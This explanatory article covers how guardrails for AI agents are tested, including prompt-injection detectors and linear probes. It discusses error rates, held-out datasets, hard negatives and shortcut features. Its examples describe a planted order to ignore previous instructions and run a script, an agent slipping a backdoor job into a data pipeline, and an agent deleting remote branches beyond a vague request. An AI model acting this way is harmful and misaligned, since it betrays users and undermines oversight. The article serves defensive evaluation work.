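# Testing agent guardrails on held-out and hard-negative cases

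## How guards are tested: splits, hard negatives and error rates

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like read files, send messages, book hotels or run commands, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. An agent guardrail, or guard, is a classifier or rule that allows or blocks an agent's input, its tool calls or its whole run. Some guards are lists of forbidden patterns. Others are small classifiers built for the purpose, or general language models prompted with a description of what to block.

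Developers mostly test a guard on cases from the same sources as its training data (an in-distribution test), and scores above 95% are common. The same guards often do much worse on cases from other sources, where they miss attacks or block ordinary work. The size of the measured drop depends on which cases the testers held out, how closely the harmless cases resemble the harmful ones, and which error rate the testers report.

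### What a guard judges

The simplest guard checks a single piece of text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that stands in front of the model, receives one string, keeps no memory of earlier requests, and either forwards or blocks the string. It usually targets prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page, document or message so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. A typical example is a web page that includes an order to ignore all previous instructions and then download and run a script.

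Other guards judge a proposed tool call before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the next call may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. A guard should block that call, because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most of its individual and team plans start in auto mode from August 14, 2026.

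A guard can also judge a whole run, often called a trajectory, which is the full sequence of steps from the user's request to the end. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,429 runs of coding agents, some of them "rogue", meaning that the agent departs from its task in a way that causes or risks harm. For example, an agent might build the data pipeline it was asked for but, halfway through, add a scheduled job that will let an outsider back in later. The pipeline works and most of the steps look normal individually, so the guard can detect the harm only by comparing the extra step with the task.

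A guard's score on one unit, whether a step, a plan or a whole run, tells us little about its score on another. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested three guards on single steps, although the guards were made for whole runs or plans. One of the three, AgentDoG, blocked 63% of the harmless steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-using agents. StepGuard, which was made for single steps, blocked 4%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore do not rank those three guards by accuracy.

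### Counting the errors

Whatever the unit, each test case has a label, harmful or harmless, and each decision is to block or to allow. The four combinations make up a confusion matrix. Felicia and colleagues tested four guards on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, where each clean run has the same task as a rogue partner and completes it faithfully. Their best guard was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a safety prompt. Its published percentages correspond to these counts, with a flag on a run counting as a block:

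| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful run | 103 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) |
| Harmless run | 6 (false positives) | 102 (true negatives) |

All the common measures are calculated from these four cells. The same test also included a guard made of 847 text patterns taken from security rule books, and the next table compares it with the GPT-4.1-mini guard.

| Measure | Definition | GPT-4.1-mini | 847 patterns |
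|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of harmful cases that the guard blocks | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless cases that the guard blocks | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Precision | share of blocked cases that are harmful | 94.5% | 52.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of harmless cases allowed | 94.9% | 54.2% |

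Some papers report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus recall.

F1 needs the most care because it ignores the harmless cases that a guard correctly allows, and it rises when harmful cases are common. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) demonstrates this on 731 agent steps, of which 525 count as unsafe. A rule that calls every step unsafe has 100% recall and 72% precision, which gives it an F1 of 0.836, but its balanced accuracy is 0.500, the same as a coin toss.

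Recall over whole runs can overstate how well a guard works, because a run counts as caught no matter when the alert fires. The 847 patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs in StepShield, but on average the first alert came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Most of those catches were false alarms that happened to occur in rogue runs.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the guard blocks anything that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and FPR, and never lowers either. The same trade-off applies to guards without a numeric score. Auto mode has a fast first stage, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The two stages use the same prompt apart from the final instruction. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone let through 6.6% of 52 real actions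 that overstepped the user's wishes, and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls from its own staff. The two stages together let through 17% of the overstepping actions and blocked 0.4% of the staff's tool calls. Error rates therefore apply to a specific configuration of a guard, including its model, prompt, rules and threshold, which the model's name alone does not identify.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Shire and Kim warn that AUC weights all operating regions equally and does not describe performance at any particular one. A guard with a high AUC can still block too many harmless cases at the threshold in use.

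These figures are all estimates from samples. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Felicia and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. McNemar's paired test is the usual way to compare two guards on the same cases.

### Precision when harm is rare

The precision of 94.5% in the table depends on a test in which half of the runs were rogue. Recall and FPR each describe one class of cases, so they do not depend on the mix. Precision does. If b is the share of harmful runs, the base rate, then

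precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

Felicia and colleagues calculate precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger collection of 7,935. Out of 10,000 runs, 810 would be rogue and 9,190 harmless. With 95.4% recall and an FPR of 5.6%, the GPT-4.1-mini guard blocks about 773 rogue runs and 515 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.60, meaning that about two in five of its blocks stop harmless runs. The pattern guard, with 86% recall and an FPR of 78%, blocks about 697 rogue runs and about 7,150 harmless ones, for a precision of about 0.09. At a base rate of 1%, the GPT-4.1-mini guard's precision would fall to about 0.15 with the same recall and FPR.

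These precisions are projections, because Felicia and colleagues measured recall and FPR on the 216 balanced runs and did not measure precision at the 8.1% base rate. The clean runs in that test were look-alikes of rogue ones, whereas over 90% of the harmless runs in the larger collection were generated independently. Look-alikes are probably harder to clear than ordinary runs, which would make the real FPR lower and the real precision higher than projected. Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates from 24% to 82%, but those benchmarks were designed to provoke failures. The share of rogue runs in ordinary use could be far smaller, which would lower precision.

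### Training, validation and test sets

A developer who trains a guard divides the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets. The developer fits the model on the training set, uses the validation set to make the remaining choices, above all the threshold, and leaves the test set untouched until those choices are final. Shire and Kim used 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for validation and 3,918 for testing. For each detector they trained, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, kept the one with the highest F1 on the validation set, and applied it unchanged to everything else.

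Guards that need no training also need to be tested on held-out cases. Someone who reads a guard's mistakes on a set of cases and then rewrites its prompt has tuned the guard on that set, even if no model weights changed. The safest test cases are therefore ones the developers have never seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding runs. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and kept another back. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the set it had kept back. Anthropic reports that the classifier now caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure is weaker evidence because it combines the held-back attacks with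 the ones Anthropic had studied.

Even an untouched test set can make a guard look better than it is if the guard relies on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but aren't what makes a case harmful. Earlier work on language and vision, including Gururangan and colleagues (2018), McCoy and colleagues (2019) and Geirhos and colleagues (2020), found models that succeed on a benchmark for the wrong reasons. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) points out that many attack collections contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label. A classifier can learn that text laid out like an office e-mail is harmless and text laid out like a known jailbreak collection is harmful, and it will be right on every test case from those two sources. Finding a cue that predicts the labels doesn't show that a given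 guard uses it, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger insist on changing the cue, leaving the rest of the case alone, and seeing whether the guard's decision changes.

### What to hold out

A guard can pass a test by relying on a shortcut if that shortcut works in both the training and test data. Testers can hold data out in several ways, and holding out a broader group leaves fewer such shortcuts.

Assigning rows at random to the training and test sets is the weakest way to split the data. Steps from one run share a request, a history and a list of tools, and prompt collections hold many rewordings of one template, so a test row often closely resembles rows in the training set. A good score shows that the guard has learned the training data's distribution, but not whether it can recognise attacks unlike those it was trained on.

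Holding out whole interactions or template families keeps variants of the training examples out of the test set. An interaction is one user request with all the steps that followed from it, and a template family is one source text with all its variants. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase and every disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split. This is essential in their data because a language model had rewritten each harmless source prompt over one to three rounds. The 216 StepShield runs likewise come from incident templates that were not used for training or for writing the detection patterns. A guard that succeeds on such a test cannot be relying on memory of a particular conversation or template, but both sides of the split still share the same tools, subject matter and habits of the people who built the data.

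In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the tester trains on all datasets but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each dataset has been held out. The method adapts an established one from research on transfer between domains, and Fomin brought it to classifiers of malicious prompts. It removes one collector's formatting, wording and labelling habits from the training data, which no split within a dataset can do. A poor result is harder to interpret, though, because the held-out dataset may contain a type of attack found nowhere else, or its makers may have drawn the line between harmful and harmless differently. If a dataset has only one class, the tester can measure either recall or the false positive rate on it, but not both.

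Leave-one-domain-out works the same way with fields of activity, such as banking or travel. Papers abbreviate both methods as LODO, so readers have to check which one a table reports. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a deliberately crude rule on 1,220 steps derived from AgentDojo. The rule looks up the tool's name and gives the label that name had most often in training, ignoring the request, the history and the arguments. Its F1 was 0.901 with whole interactions held out but only 0.495 with whole domains held out, because only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also occurs in another domain. A guard that does well on an unseen domain has therefore learned more than a list of tool names, but it may still depend on features that the benchmark's makers repeated in every domain, such as the wording of their attack templates.

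Guards can also be tested on new tool formats and new policies. A format test presents a familiar action in a different format. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger convert structured tool calls into Python code or shell commands with a program that can also convert them back, which confirms that the tool and its arguments are unchanged. The request, history and label stay fixed, so any shift in the guard's decisions beyond its ordinary random variation must come from the format. The result covers only the one style of Python and one style of shell command tested, not all the code an agent might produce.

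A policy test keeps the action the same but changes the policy, so that the right answer changes. Auto mode lets users name the servers they trust, add block rules and make exceptions, so one company may allow an upload that another considers a leak. Only a test with unfamiliar rules can show whether a guard applies the policy it is given or the one implicit in its training labels. A guard that applies a few new rules correctly may still fail on others, especially vague ones.

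These tests are all fixed, so none includes an attacker who studies the guard and adapts to it. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past twelve published defences.

### Hard negatives

Even when a dataset is wholly new to the guard, its harmless cases may be too easy. A hard negative is a harmless case that resembles a harmful one, and the guard should allow it ("negative" is the statistical term for the harmless class). In the earlier example, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the server. The guard should block that command because it went beyond what the user had clearly asked for. If the user had instead written "delete every branch on the server whose name starts with old-", the agent could issue exactly the same command, and the guard should allow it. Because the command is identical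 in both cases, the guard has to use the user's message to determine whether the deletion was authorized.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous step, such as a deletion, but then treated something that did not cover that step as consent for it. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) but had not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history.

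Harmless cases picked at random seldom pose this problem. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) describes the harmless prompts in popular public collections as often just short greetings or factual questions. On such data, a guard that only searches for words like "ignore" and "override" gets an inflated accuracy. Most tool calls in agent traffic are similarly routine. Auto mode's fast first stage allowed more than nine in ten of the 10,000 calls from Anthropic's staff, even though it was instructed to lean towards blocking. An FPR of 0.4% on that traffic is a fair estimate of how often the guard interrupts those users, but it is weak evidence of how often the guard wrongly blocks authorised deletions, which may hardly occur in the sample.

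*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates how dangerous a task looks from whether it is forbidden by building four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. The risky-looking permitted tasks are the hard negatives. Labels near the boundary are easy to get wrong, and a wrong label makes a correct block count as an error, so human annotators checked the task families. They found the intended contrast between risky-looking permitted work and routine-looking forbidden work in 98.0% of them.

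Yang and colleagues mainly test agents, whose rates for the two kinds of error can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. They also added a guard, GuardAgent, which writes a checking program and applies it to the agent's tool calls. With the guard, GPT-5.5's completion rate on the permitted tasks fell to 18.2%, while its safety rate rose by only 0.4 points. On two of the four base models, however, safety rose by more than seven points and completion barely fell, so the trade-off depends on the agent the guard is added to. Completion rates can't stand in for a guard's false-positive rate, because an agent may leave a task incomplete by failing at it as well as by refusing it.

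NotInject and the hard-benign part of PIDS-Bench play the same role for text guards. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts seeded with words common in attacks. Shire and Kim state that the false-positive rates on their set are not estimates of a deployed detector's rates, because they picked the prompts to trigger false positives. A guard that blocks a third of its hard negatives may bother almost nobody in an office where such requests are one in a thousand, but it would constantly block requests from a security team that writes about attacks all day.

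## Holding out whole datasets: eighteen collections of prompts

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Fomin tested the same kind of classifier both on new prompts from datasets it had trained on and on datasets left out of its training.

### The prompts and the probe

The harmful prompts cover several kinds of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of plain requests for harmful help, such as how to get firearms illegally, and WildJailbreak wraps such requests in role-play. In BIPIA and LLMail, the attack is inside an e-mail, table or code that the model has to process, and in InjecAgent it is inside a tool's response. Mosscap contains attempts to make a model reveal a password. Most of the harmless prompts are ordinary questions and instructions, from sets such as Dolly and OpenOrca, or e-mails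 from the energy company Enron.

Fomin kept at most 10,000 prompts from most datasets and 15,000 from BIPIA. He merged the tiny Gandalf dataset with Mosscap because they use the same system prompt, which leaves 17 datasets to hold out. Six are entirely harmful, five are entirely harmless, and six are mixed.

The classifier is a linear probe. A language model represents each token of its input (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates that list in every layer. A probe takes one such list and predicts a label from it, while the model itself stays as it was. For the main experiment, Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the 4,096 activations in the last layer at the token that ends the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole prompt, so the activations can carry information about all of it.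 The probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. Logistic regression finds the w and b that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, with a penalty on large coefficients. The probe adds almost no computation to a model that is already running, but it needs access to the model's internals, which closed commercial services do not provide.

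### Three tests of the same method

In five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles the prompts and splits them into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every prompt has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. The second test used the official test splits that came with six of the datasets. For the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trained 17 new probes, each on 16 datasets, and scored every prompt with the one probe that was not trained on its dataset. Fomin then calculated accuracy for each dataset at a threshold of 0.5, and one AUC from the pooled scores.

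| Test | New to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | individual prompts | 0.996 |
| Official test splits | individual prompts | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | the whole dataset | 0.912 |

An AUC of 0.996 means that a harmful prompt scores below a harmless one in 0.4% of random pairs. With the dataset held out, that happens in 8.8% of pairs, 22 times as often.

AUC on the official test splits was slightly higher than in cross-validation, so these splits did not reveal the gap. An official split stops a developer from picking a convenient test set, but its prompts still come from the same sources as the training prompts.

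An AUC of 0.912 is poor for a guard that must rarely interrupt harmless work. When Fomin set the threshold so that the held-out probe blocked 3.0% of the prompts in the harmless datasets, the probe caught 60% of the indirect injections (attacks planted in material the model processes) and 56% of the jailbreaks. At an FPR of 0.4%, it caught about 20% of each. Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier from Meta, caught 37% of the indirect injections and 49% of the jailbreaks at that FPR. The comparison is uneven, though, because Prompt Guard 2 was already trained, so Fomin could not hold datasets out of its training.

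The gap also appeared with three other language models:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap Fomin reports.) Cross-validation would not help in choosing among these models. All four score at least 0.996 in it, and the two Qwen models score slightly higher than Llama but do far worse on datasets they have not seen.

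### Gaps from one dataset to the next

For the six datasets with official test splits, Fomin compared accuracy on the split with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out. In this table, Jayavibhav, Qualifire and Deepset are the names of publishers of prompt-injection collections.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy, official split | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
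| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different prompts, so the gaps are approximate. The official Deepset split has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish a 2.5-point gap from chance. A small gap can mean that the probe did well with or without training on the dataset, as on SafeGuard, or that it did badly both times, as on Deepset.

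The Enron dataset contains only harmless e-mails, so a probe's accuracy on it is 100% minus its false positive rate. A probe trained on Enron e-mails blocked 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained without them blocked 17.4%. An office that installed the second probe based on the first one's score would have about one in six harmless e-mails blocked.

Results on the other datasets are just as hard to predict. With Llama-3.1-8B, the held-out probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. Model size does not explain this difference, because a probe on layer 50 of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught only 28.7%. The token position also matters. When Fomin took the activations four tokens later, after the markers that open the model's reply, recall on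 HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% and recall on LLMail fell from 71% to 29%.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

One explanation is that the probe predicts a prompt's label by detecting which dataset it came from, which could work for the 11 of the 17 datasets that have only one label. Every Mosscap prompt, for example, comes with the same system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and forbids revealing it. No harmless prompt in the collection has that text, so a probe could classify every Mosscap prompt correctly from the system prompt alone. The probe could not learn that rule with Mosscap held out of training.

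Fomin trained another classifier to predict from the activations which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw activations that the main probe uses, and 96.6% on a recoded version of activations from an earlier layer. Guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. Torralba and Efros proposed this kind of check for image recognition in 2011. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks distinguished three large modern image collections, whose makers had aimed for diversity, with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

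The dataset-identity classifier shows only that a probe could use information about which dataset a prompt came from. That information may not explain the whole gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. Half of the prompts in Jayavibhav are harmful, so recognising the dataset doesn't help a probe predict the label, yet Jayavibhav has the largest gap in the table. The average gap is 12.5 points over the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% harmful. Some pattern within these datasets must also fail to transfer. The harmful and harmless prompts in a collection may differ in style, or its makers may have used an unusual definition of harmful.

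In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for such cues directly. Their probes, each trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, reached at least 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases in each class, mostly exceeded 95% on the same task. High accuracy on these pairs of datasets therefore requires little more than information about word and phrase frequencies.

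Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63% to 92% of the edited prompts as harmful, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content, accuracy on it rose from 20–37% to 83–100% in the six combinations they tried. The rewording changed the probes' decisions but kept the meaning, so these probes depended on the form of the sentence.

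Their probes trained on much less varied data than Fomin's. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on a single harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, caught 41.7% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe, trained on every dataset in the collection except AdvBench, caught 90.8%. The two studies used different classifiers, so the variety of the training data may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

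A single activation usually mixes several concepts, which makes a probe's coefficients hard to interpret. Fomin therefore also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a given token. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or explosives. A logistic regression on these features did worse on held-out datasets (AUC 0.838) than the probe on raw activations, but it lets researchers test each feature.

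The test compares a feature's coefficient when all the datasets are in training with its coefficient when one of them is missing. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j in the full classifier and w_j^(−i) its coefficient without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without BIPIA and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15, so its retention is 0.15, and 85% of its weight depended on Mosscap. If the coefficient without Mosscap were −0.4, the ratio would be −0.2, and the feature would have switched from evidence of harm to evidence of harmlessness.

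Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) are shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B the share is 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. They also depend on the number of features counted, with shortcuts making up 25% of the top 20 and 43% of the top 200.

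Fomin divides the 14 features further. Eight are active about equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, and probably indicate little more than which dataset a prompt came from. The other six are active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts, so they look like real signs of an attack until a particular dataset is held out. One of them kept 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was held out. This division is also fragile, because only one feature would remain in the second group if the threshold were 2 instead of 1.5.

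Low retention can come from an artefact of one dataset or from a kind of attack that only one dataset contains, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. Mosscap supplies almost all of the password-extraction attacks in the collection, so a feature that truly marked such attacks would also lose its weight when Mosscap was left out. Six of the shortcut features depend on Mosscap.

### Attempts to close the gap

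If the shortcut features caused the gap, removing them should improve results on held-out datasets. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Deepset gained 2.8 points and Jayavibhav lost 2.4. Fomin attributes this result to other features that carry overlapping information and replace the removed ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment does not rule this out either, because thousands of other features remained that could identify a dataset just as well.

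Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Remedy | What it does | Change in the held-out result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | trains against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | give every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
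| Inverse-square-root weights | a milder version of the same | −0.5 |
| Category weights | balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | balances harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 per dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma) | sets the 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these is close to the gap of 8 points or more in AUC. Adversarial training had unstable effects. For example, it gained 13 points on BIPIA but lost 9 on Mosscap. Fomin acknowledges that better settings may exist.

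Subspace projection is the most informative failure. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the loss came from the particular directions that identify datasets. Deleting those dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. They also account for 9.2% of the length of the probe's coefficients, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Fomin takes this to mean that the signals for "which dataset" and "harmful or not" partly overlap, so that removing one damages the other, though the measurements are only consistent with this explanation and don't prove it.

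Research on images gave little reason to expect better. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for handling unseen domains, including domain-adversarial training, by training 45,900 networks on seven collections of images. Careful ordinary training performed as well as the specialised methods.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later improved results somewhat by changing the probe's input. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. In a leave-one-dataset-out test on 13 datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936 on Llama-3.1-8B, by 3.2 points on Gemma-4-12B, and by only 0.6 points on Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B raised the average AUC almost as much,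 but on Llama it lowered recall at an FPR of 1%, while the real labels raised it. David and Fomin did not run a matching cross-validation, so it is unknown how much of the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results the instruction closes, and they do not claim to have eliminated it.

### How the choice of datasets changes the gap

A leave-one-dataset-out average predicts performance on a new dataset only if the new one resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state this assumption for image domains. Public prompt collections are not a random sample of what a company's agents will receive, and 17 is a small sample. Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUC. The interval is narrow because it is calculated from 105,034 prompts, and it covers only uncertainty about these 17 datasets. A different 17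 could easily give a result outside it, since accuracy on single datasets runs from 42.8% to 99.6%.

An earlier IBM benchmarking study shows how much the selection matters. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained four text classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on held-back prompts from those datasets and on nine other datasets. They did not rotate which datasets were held out.

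| Classifier | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, unseen datasets | Recall, familiar | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| Random forest on single words | 0.990 | 0.951 | 61.8% | 39.6% |

AUC falls by 2 to 5 points here, much less than in Fomin's experiment. The classifiers are of a different type, but the unseen attacks were probably also easier. There were only 376 of them, and none was an injection planted in an e-mail or a tool's response. Zizzo and colleagues themselves describe one of the unseen sets, MaliciousInstruct, as similar to AdvBench, part of which was in the training data.

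Although these drops in AUC were small, DeBERTa's precision fell from 97.8% to 53.3%. Harmful prompts were rarer in the unseen data (3.5% versus 16%), which by itself would have lowered precision to about 89%. The rest of the drop came from a higher FPR, which the published figures imply rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

Related datasets can make a leave-one-dataset-out result too optimistic. When Fomin held out AdvBench, the closely related HarmBench stayed in training, and vice versa. Holding out both together cut accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, so training on other datasets in the same category apparently helped little. The lower figures are the better guide to performance on a truly new kind of attack, which has nothing closely related in the training data.

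Two other features of the experiment inflate the held-out results. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact duplicate in another dataset, so some "unseen" prompts were in the training data. For the three models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer and token position by their leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection, because it uses test results that a developer would not have in advance.

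The average can also be too low if the guard does badly on a dataset unlike anything it will meet in use. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out check on their own commercial detector with 16 public benchmarks, and it scored far below its average on one of them, ilion-bench. They attribute this to the benchmark's role-playing structure, although a vendor has an interest in explaining away its worst score. A company whose agents never receive such prompts could reasonably give that result little weight.

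Pooling may also push the AUC down. Austin, Pe'er and Korem show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) that holding out harmful cases leaves fewer of them in training, so a model tends to give lower scores to the cases that should score high. When they held out one case at a time on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Removing Mosscap lowers the harmful share of Fomin's training data from 47% to about 41%, and removing Dolly raises it to about 52%. Fomin's probes give both classes equal total weight, which should cancel most of this effect.

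The pooled AUC still compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scores may be offset from one another. David and Fomin acknowledge such offsets in their later results. But offsets can't be the whole explanation, because within a mixed dataset one probe scores both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and the AUC still ranges from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

The method also requires control over the training data, which a buyer of a finished guard does not have. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead directly measures the overlap between training and test data for prompt-injection detectors.

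The test was fixed, so no attacker adapted to the probe. The LLMail prompts come from a Microsoft challenge in which contestants adapted their e-mails to the defences they faced, but Fomin's probe was not one of those defences. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap may still be easy to evade on purpose. An attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that gets through, whereas accuracy on a held-out dataset is an average over wordings chosen without this probe in mind.

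## Public benchmark prompts and newly written ones: ten guard models

Someone choosing among finished guards can't hold out datasets as Fomin did, but can write new prompts and compare the guards' results on them with their results on public prompts. Young (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using ten guards that anyone can download. The guards are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, most of them by large developers such as Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Each guard classified 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 newly written.

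Accuracy in this table is the share of prompts on which the guard's verdict matched the label.

| Guard | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Rank, all | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 1 | 5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 | 3 |
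| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 4 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 5 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 7 | 2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 8 | 6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 9 | 8 |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 38.0% | about 41% | about 10% | 31 | 10 | 10 |

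Young's table of accuracy on public and new prompts omits LlamaGuard-7B. The two approximate figures for that guard are calculated from its overall accuracy of 38.0% and a 31-point gap in one of the paper's charts, which matches no other guard.

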